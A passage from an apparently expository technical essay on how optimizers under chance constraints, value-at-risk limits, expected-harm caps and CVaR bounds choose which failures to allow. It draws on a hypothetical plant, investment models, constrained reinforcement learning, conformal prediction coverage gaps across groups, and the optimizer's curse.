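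Owners who face a high price may argue that it proves the threshold is too strict, and sometimes they are right. If the price grows without limit as ε shrinks, then for any finite W there is a threshold below which safety costs more than society would pay for it. Blanchet and colleagues mention requirements as strict as one in a billion in bridge design and aircraft control. Some regulators deliberately accept a price above W by requiring a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

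But whether the threshold is too loose or too strict depends on W as well as λ, and W depends on how bad the harm is. Suppose the plant's costs are in pounds and its harm is in injuries. Guarding against scenario 991 would then cost £991 a year and remove a 0.1% chance of 982 injuries, which is about £1,009 per injury prevented. If society would pay £2,000 to prevent an injury, the 1% threshold is too loose, despite the high price of £990,000 per harmful event.

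The comparison also depends on whose gains count as performance. If every guard reduces output and the price of the plant's product doubles, the guards cost the owners twice as much and λ doubles, but the neighbours face the same injuries as before. A higher λ justifies a looser threshold only if the owners' extra profit counts as a benefit to society, and even then the people who bear the risk may not share in that profit.

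Finally, an error in the world model distorts the calculated value of extra permitted risk. If scenario 990 is really ten times as likely as the model assumes, dropping its guard still saves 990 units but adds a full percentage point of risk. The true value is then 99 units per 0.1 percentage point, a tenth of the calculated one. Wherever the model underestimates risk in this way, keeping the threshold appears to sacrifice more than it does, and the case for relaxing it looks stronger than it should.

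## Which failures does the optimizer choose?

Any mix of harms with the same total probability satisfies a bound on the probability of harm equally well, so the optimizer picks the mix that gives the best objective value. Severity affects this choice only indirectly, when severe harms differ from mild ones in how likely they are or how much preventing them worsens the objective.

### A packing problem

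An optimizer under a chance constraint chooses which failures to allow much as a traveller packs a suitcase under a weight limit. To carry the most valuable load, the traveller packs the items with the most value per kilogram. Similarly, the optimizer allows the failures that would cost the most money to prevent per unit of probability.

Suppose that scenario *j* has probability p_j, that guarding against it costs c_j, and that at most one scenario occurs each year. The optimizer chooses a set of unguarded scenarios to

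maximise Σ c_j, subject to Σ p_j ≤ ε,

where both sums run over the unguarded scenarios. It ranks the scenarios by c_j / p_j, the saving per unit of probability, and drops guards from the top of the list until it has used the allowance. If the next guard doesn't fit, a weighted coin toss uses up the remainder.

The optimizer saves the most by first dropping the guards whose removal saves the most per percentage point of added risk. Suppose a plan instead drops a guard to save 40 units per percentage point but keeps another whose removal would save 50. Moving a tenth of a percentage point of risk from the first guard's scenario to the second's would save one more unit without changing the total risk.

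*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) uses a general form of this result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing. The lowest-cost way to cover at least 1 − ε of the total probability is to cover every point where the ratio of probability to cost exceeds some cut-off. In the plant, the covered points are the guarded scenarios, so the system leaves unguarded those where a guard would remove the least risk relative to its cost.

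The optimizer ranks scenarios without regard to the size of the harm. In the thousand-scenario example, all scenarios are equally likely, so it ranks them only by the cost of guarding against them. The most expensive guards protect against the worst harms, so the optimizer uses the whole allowance to leave scenarios 991 to 1,000 unguarded.

| Ten unguarded scenarios | Yearly saving | Chance of harm | Expected yearly harm |
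|---|---|---|---|
| The mildest | 55 | 1% | 0.0004 |
| Ten drawn at random | 5,005 on average | 1% | 3.34 on average |
| The optimizer's choice | 9,955 | 1% | 9.91 |

All three plans receive the same certificate. Compared with a random choice, the optimizer roughly doubles the saving and triples the expected harm. An accident causes 991 units of harm on average under the optimizer's choice, compared with 334 under the random choice.

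Severe harms can also fill the allowance because they are rare. Suppose two guards each cost 100 units a year. One prevents a leak that has a 0.5% chance of happening and would injure one person. The other prevents an explosion that has a 0.01% chance of happening and would injure a thousand. Dropping the leak guard saves 200 units per percentage point of risk added, while dropping the explosion guard saves 10,000. The optimizer therefore drops the explosion guard first, although it prevents twenty times as many injuries on average. A 1% allowance has room for two such leak risks or a hundred such explosion risks. Since catastrophes are usually rarer than minor accidents, they can fill the allowance even when they cost no more to prevent.

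### The investor who insures against all but the worst

By the late 1990s, many banks managed risk by capping their value at risk. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out what a rational investor would do under such a cap.

Their investor starts with wealth W(0) and trades stocks and bonds until a fixed date T. In their model, the investor can buy any pattern of final wealth across the possible states of the market, provided that the budget covers its price. The problem is then to choose the final wealth W(T) in each state:

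maximise E[u(W(T))],

subject to E[ξ(T) · W(T)] ≤ ξ(0) · W(0) and P(W(T) ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α.

u is the investor's utility, which rises more slowly as wealth grows. F is the wealth floor, and α is the permitted probability of ending below it. The *state price* ξ(T) is the cost of receiving one more pound in a given state, divided by that state's probability. It is high in bad times, when money is scarce and people value it most. The inequality containing ξ is the budget constraint.

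Without the floor, the investor would choose the wealth at which an extra pound adds just enough utility to justify its price. Basak and Shapiro write this as W(T) = I(yξ), where I is the inverse of marginal utility and y is the Lagrange multiplier on the budget. With the floor, the optimal final wealth falls into three regions:

- In good states, where ξ is low, the investor follows the same rule, I(yξ), and ends above the floor.
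- In intermediate states, the investor buys enough insurance to end exactly at the floor.
- In the worst states, where ξ is highest, the investor buys no insurance and returns to I(yξ), well below the floor.

The worst region begins at the level that the state price exceeds with probability α. This boundary doesn't depend on the investor's wealth or taste for risk, so investors for whom the constraint binds all leave the same states uninsured.

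The packing argument explains why. Insuring a state means topping up its wealth from I(yξ) to F. In a worse state, each pound of the top-up costs more and the investor needs more pounds. The top-up also brings more utility there, but not enough to make up for the higher price. In utility terms, the net cost of insuring a state rises with ξ at the rate

y · (F − I(yξ)),

which is positive wherever the uninsured investor would end below the floor. The constraint gives the same credit for insuring any two states of equal probability, so the investor insures the cheaper ones and leaves the dearest uninsured.

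One of Basak and Shapiro's settings has a one-year horizon, a floor at 90% of starting wealth, and a 1% permitted probability of ending below that floor. By their formulas, an unconstrained investor with logarithmic utility would end below the floor about 28% of the time. The constrained investor does so only 1% of the time, but then ends with 40% of starting wealth or less, never between 40% and 90%. In the mildest of these outcomes, the unconstrained investor would still have about 45%.

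The constrained investor loses more in the worst states because insuring the intermediate states costs money. With the same budget, the investor must accept less wealth in every other state, about 11% less in this example. Basak and Shapiro prove that, under standard assumptions about preferences and prices, the expected loss in the worst states is never smaller than an unconstrained investor's. In the cases they calculated, the present value of the shortfall in those states was only 1% to 10% larger. They still regard this as a failure for a rule that regulators adopted to prevent ruinous losses, and they propose limiting expected losses instead.

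The constraint also changes how the investor trades before the final date. When the market has fallen close to the boundary of the worst region, the investor puts a larger share of wealth into stocks than an unconstrained investor would. If prices recover, the larger stock holding lifts final wealth to the floor. If prices fall further, the investor ends below the floor, where the constraint does not limit the size of the loss.

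Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, added sudden price jumps to the model. The solution has the same three regions, and the investor still leaves the worst states uninsured. But insurance against jumps usually costs more than their true frequency would justify, and as this extra charge grows, the investor moves closer to full insurance. The constrained investor is then richer than an unconstrained one in more of the bad states halfway to the horizon. Zhang and colleagues conclude that jumps alleviate the problem.

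The evidence at the investment horizon is mixed. In the example without a jump premium, the constrained investor's final wealth in the worst 1% of states is about 11% lower than an unconstrained investor's. With a premium, where market prices imply jumps at twice their true frequency, it is about 25% lower. But the premium narrows the relative difference in their shortfalls below the floor. At the edge of the worst region, the constrained investor's shortfall is 11% larger without the premium but only 6% larger with it, because the unconstrained investor then loses nearly everything too.

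### After the first violation

An optimizer can also save money by changing what happens after a failure begins, because a chance constraint over a whole run counts only the first violation.

In Schmid and colleagues' exact method, the optimizer earns a reward of λ if the run stays safe to the end. After the first violation it can no longer earn that reward, so it switches to the policy with the lowest expected cost, regardless of safety.

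One experiment simulated a vehicle that moves at constant speed while random disturbances push it around. Its cost at each step is the square of its distance from a central point, and it must avoid a forbidden area throughout the run with 90% probability. The experiment compared the exact method with one based on Boole's inequality, which adds a penalty for every step in the forbidden area. Both policies were tuned to be 90% safe. Once in the forbidden area, the Boole policy hurried out, while the exact method's optimal policy carried on through it. The average cost was 7,580 for the Boole policy and 7,260 for the optimal one, about 4% less.

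In the fishery, the optimal policy fishes hard early. If the stock falls below the level from which it can recover, the constraint is already broken, so the policy catches whatever fish remain. This yields 130.13 units of fish on average, compared with 121.69 for an equally safe policy with repeated penalties. The penalized policy protects the stock until near the end, when only a few penalties can accumulate, and then deliberately crashes it.

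Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications because the controller deliberately violates the constraint. Their problem averages the objective and safety over infinitely many attempts from the same starting point, so a deliberate failure is worthwhile if it improves the average objective enough. When every safe action scores poorly on the objective, the optimal policy may choose an action that will probably violate the constraint. More training can correct the short-sighted choices that an undertrained reinforcement learning agent may make, but it would not remove these violations, because they are part of the optimal solution.

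In their view, the formulation suits tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, repeat indefinitely, and have a constraint that no longer matters once the system breaks it. A real fishery doesn't meet these conditions, because nobody restores the stock after a collapse and the people who depend on the fishery would still care how many fish survived.

### Cheap failures can be mild

The failures an optimizer chooses need not be severe. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulated a delivery robot that had to reach a target within 15 steps, without hitting an obstacle, at least 60% of the time. The optimizer minimized the total effort of driving. A run counted as unsafe if the robot entered a forbidden area or failed to arrive in time.

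The standard optimal policy used its permitted failures mostly to abandon trips. In many of the failed runs, the robot stayed near its starting point, which avoided almost all of the trip's cost. With a higher failure limit, the robot stayed there more often, but the cost of successful trips did not change.

Schmid and colleagues object that the driving cost of a failed delivery is irrelevant, just as an airline gains nothing from the fuel saved by a crash. They therefore changed the objective to count only the cost of successful runs. With that change alone, the optimizer could have removed an expensive run's cost from the total by making the run fail. To prevent this, they also let the optimizer ignore expensive successful runs, as long as the remaining successes had a total probability of at least 60%.

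| Obstacle course | Standard policy, failed runs | Standard policy, successful runs | New policy, failed runs | New policy, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 16.38 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 16.23 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 9.21 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

Under the new policy, the average driving cost of successful trips fell on all four courses, by 1% to 24%. But the robot now failed during risky manoeuvres close to obstacles, which Schmid and colleagues describe as "collateral damage". If a collision is worse than an undelivered parcel, the standard policy's failures were milder. The safety constraint does not distinguish between collisions and undelivered parcels because both count as unsafe.

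The optimizer therefore does not always use the permitted risk on the worst harms. Suppose that guarding the plant against scenario *i* cost 1,001 − *i* units instead of *i*. The optimizer would then leave the ten mildest scenarios unguarded. It would still save 9,955 units at a 1% risk, but the expected yearly harm would be about 0.0004 units, some 26,000 times less than before.

In Basak and Shapiro's market, the worst losses are the most expensive to insure against, because money paid out in the worst states has the highest price. In engineering, the relationship between cost and severity depends on the hazard. A cheap shut-off valve may prevent a plant's worst spills, while preventing every small drip may require constant maintenance. A regulator could check how the two are related by ranking the guards by their saving per unit of probability and seeing what the top ones prevent.

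### Who bears the failures

When a bound averages over a population, the optimizer can also save money by leaving particular people unprotected. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system serves 100,000 patients a year and may harm at most 1% of them. All 1,000 permitted harms could fall on a group of 5,000 patients, who would face a 20% risk while everyone else faced none.

If a group makes up a share π of the population, a bound of ε allows its members a risk of up to ε/π. If the group's share is no larger than ε, the bound allows harm to every member.

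An optimizer concentrates failures in this way when protecting some people takes more resources than protecting others. *Locating helicopter ambulance bases in Iceland* (Gunnarsson, Björnsdóttir and colleagues, 2023) points out that a common way to place ambulance bases, maximising the number of people a crew can reach within a given time, favours densely populated areas over remote ones. A base near a town brings more people within reach than a base in a remote valley, so the people whom ambulances cannot reach in time tend to live in remote places.

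Research on *conformal prediction* has measured this kind of concentration. The method uses a forecaster's errors on past cases to turn each new forecast into a range of values, or a set of possible labels, that contains the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%, called the *coverage*. A failure is a case where the truth lies outside the range or set. Such a failure is a wrong forecast and may not injure anyone, but the standard guarantee averages over the population, as the hospital's rule does.

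The packing argument applies directly to sets of labels. Sadinle and colleagues look for the sets with the smallest average size that contain the true label at the required rate. Every label adds one to a set's size, but an unlikely label barely raises the chance that the set contains the true one. The optimal sets therefore leave out the least likely labels. In one of their examples, 5% of cases belong to a rare class whose measurements overlap with those of the common class. When the sets must contain the true label in 95% of cases overall, the optimal sets contain it in about 98.7% of the common cases but only about 24% of the rare ones.

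*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) reports the same pattern in data on drug molecules. The paper uses a standard conformal method, with a scoring rule from Sadinle and colleagues, to predict whether compounds can enter the brain. The target coverage was 90% and overall coverage was 90.2%, but coverage was 98.1% for the compounds that can enter and only 64.8% for the 23% that cannot. In a dataset where 8% of compounds had failed clinical trials because of toxicity, coverage for those compounds was 4.2%. In a dataset with two classes of nearly equal size, there was almost no gap in coverage between them.

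In the brain data, the common class is 3.26 times as large as the rare one, and its coverage is 8.1 points above the 90% target. For overall coverage to be exactly 90%, coverage of the rare class would have to be about 26 points below the target. The measured shortfall was smaller, at 25.2 points, because overall coverage was slightly above 90%.

The rare class may also be the dangerous one. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), a conformal method met its overall guarantee on images of skin lesions, but its coverage was above the target for harmless moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma.

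In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of Alzheimer's markers, such as protein deposits and memory scores, up to four years ahead in patients with or at risk of the disease. With the same margin of error for everyone, coverage averaged 6.1 percentage points below the target in groups with high genetic risk or severe disease. The average shortfall was zero for groups defined by sex, age, education or race, although coverage was about 5 points too low for people over 80 and up to 9 points too low for people with little schooling.

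Zhong and colleagues trace part of the shortfall to patients whose outcomes are unusually hard to predict. The method used one margin for everyone, and a margin wide enough for most people is too narrow for these patients. Collecting more data would not close the gap. The sickest patients' outcomes fell outside the margin more often, although nobody designed the method to neglect them.

An obvious response is to require the bound to hold in every group separately. *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) calls this "equalized coverage" and achieves it with any forecaster, for groups named in advance, by calculating a separate margin for each. A group with little data may get a much wider range, which at least reveals the forecaster's weakness.

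This protection makes the prediction sets larger. With separate thresholds for each class, Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov raised coverage for the compounds that cannot enter the brain from 64.8% to 90.3%, but the average set grew from 1.05 labels to 1.26. In the toxicity data, which has only two labels, the average set grew from 0.99 labels to 1.75, so the method could no longer rule out either label for most compounds.

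Small groups are also a problem because the method needs at least 19 past cases from a group to give a finite range with 95% coverage. If researchers use the largest past error as the margin in smaller groups, coverage with *n* cases is only *n*/(*n* + 1), or 90% with nine cases. When Zhong and colleagues calculated a separate margin for each group with a 95% target, coverage was 58% for patients with two copies of a high-risk gene variant. Pooling data across repeated splits of the sample, and never letting a group's margin fall below the general one, raised coverage to 93%.

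Setting a separate threshold for each group can make coverage less equal. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), a single threshold with a 90% target gave twelve groups defined by race and education coverage ranging from 86.7%, for Black college graduates, to 92.3%. Separate thresholds raised coverage for Black college graduates to 92.5%, but also raised it in groups that were already above the target, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups widened.

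A bound for each group still averages over the people in that group. Under separate 1% limits for urban and rural patients, a hospital system could concentrate the rural harms in the villages furthest from a clinic. Smaller groups would reduce this problem but leave less data for each. Sadinle and colleagues cite a proof that, for continuous measurements, a method that makes no assumptions about the data can guarantee coverage for every individual only by returning every possible label.

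## Does limiting the size of harm solve the problem?

Limiting the size of harm changes which failures an optimizer allows, often for the better, but the optimizer still uses up nearly everything the limit permits.

One reason to limit the size of harm is that a chance constraint does little to restrict it. *On the inadequacy of VaR-based risk management* (Ravat, Shanbhag and Sowers, 2014) studies risk-seeking traders who face only a value-at-risk limit. If possible losses have an upper bound, the traders accumulate risk of about that size, and if they don't, the traders can take on unlimited risk and still comply.

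### A cap on expected harm

A cap on expected harm has the same form as the cost limit in a CMDP. In the packing problem, each unguarded scenario uses up an amount of the cap equal to its probability times its harm, instead of its probability alone. The optimizer therefore drops the guards that save the most per unit of expected harm.

In the thousand-scenario plant, guarding against scenario *i* costs *i* units and prevents *i*²/1,000,000 units of expected harm. Dropping the guard therefore saves 1,000,000/*i* units of cost for each unit of expected harm it allows. This ratio is highest for the mildest scenarios, whereas under the chance constraint the most severe scenarios ranked highest.

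Suppose the regulator replaces the 1% bound with a cap of 3.338 units on expected yearly harm, the average for ten unguarded scenarios drawn at random. The optimizer now leaves the 215 mildest scenarios unguarded and saves 23,220 units a year, more than twice the 9,955 it saved before. The worst possible accident shrinks from 1,000 units of harm to about 46, but the chance of some harm rises from 1% to 21.5%. Expected harm is 3.336 units, just under the cap. The optimizer could use up the remainder by leaving scenario 216 unguarded with a small probability, which would save about ten more units on average.

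The owners save more under the cap, and expected harm is lower, because the 1% bound was wasteful. Under that bound, they had to spend one unit guarding against scenario 1, which prevented a millionth of a unit of expected harm, but could leave scenario 1,000 unguarded, where spending 1,000 units would have prevented a whole unit. Under the cap, they keep every guard that costs less than about 4,640 units per unit of expected harm prevented and drop the others.

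The failures are mild only because of how the plant's costs happen to rise. If guarding against scenario *i* cost *i*³/1,000,000 units, the saving per unit of expected harm would increase with severity. The optimizer would start by leaving scenarios 998, 999 and 1,000 unguarded, which uses 2.99 of the 3.338 units of expected harm allowed. Accidents would then be rare but as bad as the plant can produce. The cap permits this because it treats a 0.1% chance of 1,000 injuries the same as one certain injury.

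### The average of the worst cases

A regulator could instead cap CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases. In the plant's original plan, scenarios 991 to 1,000 make up the worst 1% of years, so the 1% CVaR is 991 units. The 1% value at risk is zero, because harm exceeds zero in only 1% of years.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to calculate CVaR without first finding the value at risk. If L(x) is the uncertain loss under decision x, then

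CVaR_ε(x) = min over z of { z + (1/ε) · E[max(L(x) − z, 0)] }.

Raising z by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by P(L > z)/ε times that amount. The total therefore falls as long as P(L > z) is above ε, and it reaches its minimum at the value at risk, where P(L > z) falls to ε. There, the second term is the average amount by which the worst losses exceed z, so adding z gives the average of the worst losses.

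For the plant's original plan, z = 0 gives 0 + 100 × 9.91 = 991, and z = 500 gives 500 + 491 = 991. Every z from 0 to 982 gives the same total, and the lowest such z, 0, is the value at risk. The first proof covered only losses that vary continuously. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to models built from separate scenarios, like the plant's.

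The formula's main practical benefit is convexity. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a search cannot get stuck in a poor solution. If L(x) is convex in x for every outcome, then L(x) − z is convex in x and z together. Taking the larger of this and zero, averaging over outcomes and minimising over z all preserve convexity. Value at risk is not convex in general and can have many local minima.

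When the model consists of *q* sampled outcomes and the loss is linear in x, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly even when it is large. For each sample *k*, the program adds a variable u_k that must be at least zero and at least L_k(x) − z. The CVaR is then at most K if some choice of z and the u_k satisfies

z + (u₁ + … + u_q)/(εq) ≤ K.

*Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit et al., 2024) points out two further advantages of CVaR. Value at risk never exceeds CVaR, so if the 1% CVaR is at most 100 units, the probability of losing more than 100 units is at most 1%. The CVaR of two combined risks also never exceeds the sum of their separate CVaRs, but value at risk lacks this property. For example, two independent machines, each with a 0.8% chance of failing, both have a 1% value at risk of zero. The chance that at least one fails is about 1.6%, so their joint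 value at risk is positive.

But a CVaR cap does little to limit harms outside the tail. Suppose the plant's regulator caps the 1% CVaR at 333.8 units, again the average for ten random scenarios. The optimizer can now leave the 582 mildest scenarios unguarded, because the worst ten of them average 333.5 units. (Swapping guards could save at most two more units.) Some harm then occurs in 58.2% of years, and expected harm is 65.9 units, more than six times as much as under the original 1% bound. The optimizer can add harms outside the worst 1% of years without raising the CVaR, even if they are almost as bad as the harms within that 1%.

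### Thresholds that tighten as harm grows

A regulator can also set several probability limits, with stricter ones for more severe harm. For the plant, these might be 10% a year for any harm, 1% for harm of at least 10 units, and 0.1% for harm of at least 100 units.

In each tier, the optimizer picks the most harmful scenarios that the limit allows it to leave unguarded. These are scenario 1,000, then scenarios 308 to 316, which do just under 100 units of harm each, and then scenarios 10 to 99, which do less than 10 units each. Within a tier, the limit doesn't depend on the size of the harm, and neither did the original bound. The highest tier has no maximum harm, so the one scenario it permits is the worst in the plant.

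| Limit | Unguarded scenarios | Yearly saving | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of harm | 991–1,000 | 9,955 | 1% | 9.91 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm of 3.338 | 1–215 | 23,220 | 21.5% | 3.34 | 46 |
| 1% CVaR of 333.8 | 1–582 | 169,653 | 58.2% | 65.9 | 339 |
| Three tiers | 10–99, 308–316, 1,000 | 8,713 | 10% | 2.20 | 1,000 |

Narrower tiers leave the optimizer less room to increase harm. A cap on expected harm already works like a continuous series of tiers, with a probability limit for every size of harm, because the probability of a harm of at least *h*, multiplied by *h*, cannot exceed the expected harm. A cap of 3.338 therefore limits the chance of 100 units or more to about 3.3%, and the chance of 1,000 units or more to about 0.33%.

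*Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) uses several CVaR limits at different levels to shape the whole distribution of losses. The 100% CVaR is the average loss, so combining a limit on the 1% CVaR with a limit below 65.9 units on the 100% CVaR would rule out the plan that leaves 582 scenarios open.

### An investor who limits expected losses

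The investor who met a value-at-risk limit by leaving the worst market states uninsured behaves differently under a limit on the size of losses. Basak and Shapiro propose capping the present value of the shortfall below the wealth floor F:

E[ξ(T) · max(F − W(T), 0)] ≤ ℓ.

As before, W(T) is final wealth and ξ(T) is the state price, which is high in bad times. The cap ℓ is an amount of money.

The investor behaves as before in good and intermediate states, but now buys partial insurance in the worst ones. Under the value-at-risk limit, raising wealth partway to the floor did not help meet the limit, because the state still counted as a loss. Under the new cap, every extra pound below the floor reduces the measured loss in proportion to its price, ξ. The effective price of that pound therefore falls from z₁ξ to (z₁ − z₂)ξ, where z₁ is the multiplier on the investor's budget and z₂ is the multiplier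 on the loss cap. Basak and Shapiro prove that the investor then has at least as much wealth in the worst states as an unconstrained investor would.

In the earlier one-year example, suppose the investor with logarithmic utility caps expected losses at 1% of starting wealth. By Basak and Shapiro's formulas, this investor ends below the floor about 3.3% of the time, compared with 1% under the value-at-risk limit. But at the edge of the worst 1% of states, the investor has about 74% of starting wealth, compared with 40% under the value-at-risk limit. As in the plant example, losses become more frequent but much smaller. In good states, the two limits cost the investor about the same amount. With the cap on expected losses, the investor also never puts a larger share of wealth into stocks than an unconstrained investor would.

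Basak and Shapiro report that in many realistic cases, losses in the worst states are two to ten times as large under a value-at-risk limit as under a loss cap. The most extreme ratios compare a loose probability limit with a tight loss cap, so they partly reflect how strict each limit is. Three of their comparisons for the logarithmic investor over a three-month horizon give a fairer estimate of what limiting the size of losses achieves, because total expected losses are roughly equal under the two limits. In those comparisons, losses in the worst states are 1.3 to 2 times as large under the value-at-risk limit as under the loss cap.

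### Frequency and severity limits on the same decisions

*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) compared the two kinds of limit in four simulated settings: sepsis treatment, tumour treatment, intensive care based on real patient records, and aircraft engine maintenance. In each setting, a program chose among 21 to 25 ready-made strategies, such as rules for when to overhaul an engine. Each strategy used treatments, doses or crew-hours, and the undesirable event was exceeding a budget for them.

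The simulators gave each strategy's true results, so Kim and Jang could score every choice exactly. They added random errors of about 15% to the figures the program used. One rule chose the strategy with the best outcome among those whose estimated chance of an overrun was at most ε. Another required the CVaR of resource use, at the same ε, to stay within the budget.

At the same ε, the CVaR rule was far stricter. Across the tolerances tested, the true overrun rate under the chance rule reached 75% to 91% of the permitted rate, depending on the setting. Under the CVaR rule, it never exceeded 31% of the permitted rate, and in engine maintenance it never exceeded 10%. The CVaR rule also more often failed to find an acceptable strategy. With a 5% tolerance in engine maintenance, it recommended nothing in 32.6% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the chance rule.

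To separate the type of limit from its strictness, Kim and Jang then compared the rules at settings that produced the same true overrun rate. In the three medical settings, outcomes differed by at most 0.58 percentage points on average. In engine maintenance, the CVaR rule did 4.9 points better, but almost all of that difference came from one decision. With a budget of three crew-hours, only two strategies stayed within the budget on average, and the better one was about 56 points more likely to avoid an engine failure. The CVaR rule chose the better strategy at a tolerance of 100%, where it limits only average use. That strategy overran the budget about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore not evidence that taking severe overruns into account improves decisions.

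The two rules nearly tied in the other settings, probably because of the strategies available. In each setting, the strategies ranged from cautious to aggressive on a single scale, so one that exceeded the budget more often would usually also exceed it by more. This left little opportunity under either rule to select rare but enormous overruns, as the plant's optimizer did.

When only average use was limited, to a budget of 12 sepsis treatments, the chosen strategies exceeded the budget in 42.7% of cases, compared with 12.6% when the chance of exceeding it was limited to 20%. But the chance limit also reduced survival more. Survival was 26.6 percentage points lower than under the best strategy whose average use fitted the budget, compared with 3.5 points lower when only average use was limited.

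Kim and Jang recommend limiting the frequency of overruns when their size hardly matters, as with a maintenance crew's hours, and limiting their severity when harm grows with size, as with cumulative exposure to a treatment. *Stochastic Programming with Probability Constraints* (Andrieu, Cohen and Vázquez-Abad, 2007) makes a similar distinction. When a power company cannot meet demand, it matters how much demand goes unmet and for how long. But if a certain pressure is fatal, the amount by which the pressure exceeds that level is irrelevant, and an average of the values beyond it has no useful meaning.

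### Estimating the worst cases

Limits on the size of harm depend on the worst cases, which have the least data. Kim and Jang's program used 200 simulated costs per strategy, so at a 5% tolerance it estimated CVaR by averaging only the ten highest.

*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) shows that this scarcity is sometimes unavoidable. Its proof adds blank examples, which always have zero loss, to an ordinary learning problem, so that only a fraction τ of the examples carry information. The CVaR at level τ then equals the average loss on the informative examples. In such a problem, minimising the 1% CVaR with 10,000 examples is about as hard as ordinary learning with 100.

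Heavy tails make the estimates less stable. According to *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), CVaR depends on a cut-off that must be estimated from the same data as the tail average, and a few extreme losses can distort the result in small samples. One remedy is to truncate extreme losses before averaging, which steadies the estimate but introduces some bias. In a safety limit, this bias is dangerous because it understates the harm from catastrophes.

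A single missing scenario can also affect a severity limit much more than a chance constraint. Suppose the plant's model omits a disaster with a yearly probability of one in 100,000 and a harm of a million units. The true chance of harm is only 0.001 percentage points higher than the model's, but expected harm is 10 units higher, three times the cap of 3.338. A simulation of 10,000 years would miss the disaster about 90% of the time. The chance constraint is less sensitive to this error only because it doesn't account for the size of the harm.

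### One scale for every kind of harm

Any limit on total or average severity needs a common scale for injuries, deaths, polluted rivers and any other harm. The optimizer then trades these harms against one another at the rates the scale sets, and it gains most by trading toward harms that the scale underrates.

Suppose the plant's scale mistakenly rates the harm from scenario 1,000 at 100 units instead of 1,000. Leaving that scenario unguarded then uses only 0.1 units of the 3.338-unit cap. The optimizer drops its guard, along with those for the 212 mildest scenarios, and saves 23,578 units instead of 23,220. This saves an extra 358 units but leaves the plant's worst accident unguarded, and the true expected harm is 4.2 units, which is above the cap.

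Irreversible harms are even harder to place on a scale. If the extinction of a species counts as infinite harm, any policy with even a tiny chance of causing it has infinite expected harm and breaks the cap. This often rules out every usable policy, because none has a chance of exactly zero. If the regulator instead assigns the extinction a large finite value, the optimizer may accept some chance of it in exchange for enough small improvements elsewhere.

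Separate constraints remove the need to set an exchange rate between different kinds of harm. Andrieu and colleagues recommend a separate constraint for any objective that is hard to express in the same unit as the others, such as staying alive. A regulator could set separate caps on the expected cost of property damage, the expected number of injuries and the probability of an irreversible loss.

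The drawback is that the optimizer can use up each allowance separately. Suppose the plant's scenarios 901 to 1,000 cause irreversible damage. The regulator limits their total probability to 0.1% and applies the 3.338-unit cap only to the other 900. The optimizer then leaves the 215 mildest scenarios and scenario 1,000 unguarded. Under the single cap, it had guarded against scenario 1,000 because leaving it unguarded would have used almost a third of the allowance. The separate constraint, meant to give special protection against irreversible damage, has made such damage more likely. Keeping those scenarios under the general cap as well would prevent this, but would bring back the common scale.

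The separate limits also imply an exchange rate between irreversible accidents and other harm, which nobody chose. At this solution, loosening the limit on irreversible accidents would reduce cost at a rate of about 1,000,000 units per expected accident, while loosening the limit on other harm would reduce it at a rate of about 4,640 per unit of harm. Avoiding one irreversible accident therefore counts as much as avoiding about 215 units of other harm. Changing either limit can change that rate, even if nobody's view of the harms has changed.

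Protecting several criteria without fixing their relative importance can also rule out too many plans. Multivariate stochastic dominance, one strict approach, requires a plan to be at least as good as a benchmark under a broad range of preferences over all the criteria together. *Optimization with multivariate conditional value-at-risk constraints* says this requirement is often too conservative in practice and proposes a CVaR-based comparison instead.

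## Is the chosen policy riskier than its estimate says?

Nobody can observe a policy's true probability of harm, so developers estimate it, for example by running the policy many times in a simulator and counting the harms. The count depends partly on chance. Even if the estimates are right on average, the policy that an optimizer picks is usually riskier than its estimate, because policies whose estimates are too low by chance are more likely to pass the safety test.

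### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for decisions in general. Suppose a company compares three projects that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so each estimate is unbiased. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a company that always picks the project with the highest estimate gets, on average, 0.85 less than it expects.

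The argument holds for any set of unbiased estimates. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. On average, the best option's estimate equals its true value, which is at least as high as the chosen option's true value. So the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if errors can change the choice.

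The effect weakens when one option is clearly better than the others. In a 2007 correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler report that it weakens more slowly than they first reported. When the true values are two units apart, the company picks the best project 92% of the time but still overestimates its choice by 0.21 on average, rather than the 0.05 they first calculated. The effect grows with the number of options. If all the options are worth zero, the highest of 100 estimates averages about 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2.

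### When the search follows a noisy safety test

Under a safety bound, the optimizer looks for the best performance among policies whose estimated risk is at most ε. The estimate is r + e, where r is the true risk and e is a random error that averages zero. A policy passes if

e ≤ ε − r.

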